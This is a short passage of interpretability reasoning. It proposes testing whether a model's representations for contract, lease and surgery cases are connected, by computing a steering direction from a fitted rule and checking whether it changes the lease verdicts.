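The second row is the only real evidence for separate representations, but it doesn't show whether those representations are a family or a function of context. To find out, the researcher has to compute a contract direction from a rule fitted to the other domains and steer the model with it. If the computed direction changes the lease verdicts and the surgery direction doesn't, the two domains are connected even though they don't share a direction.
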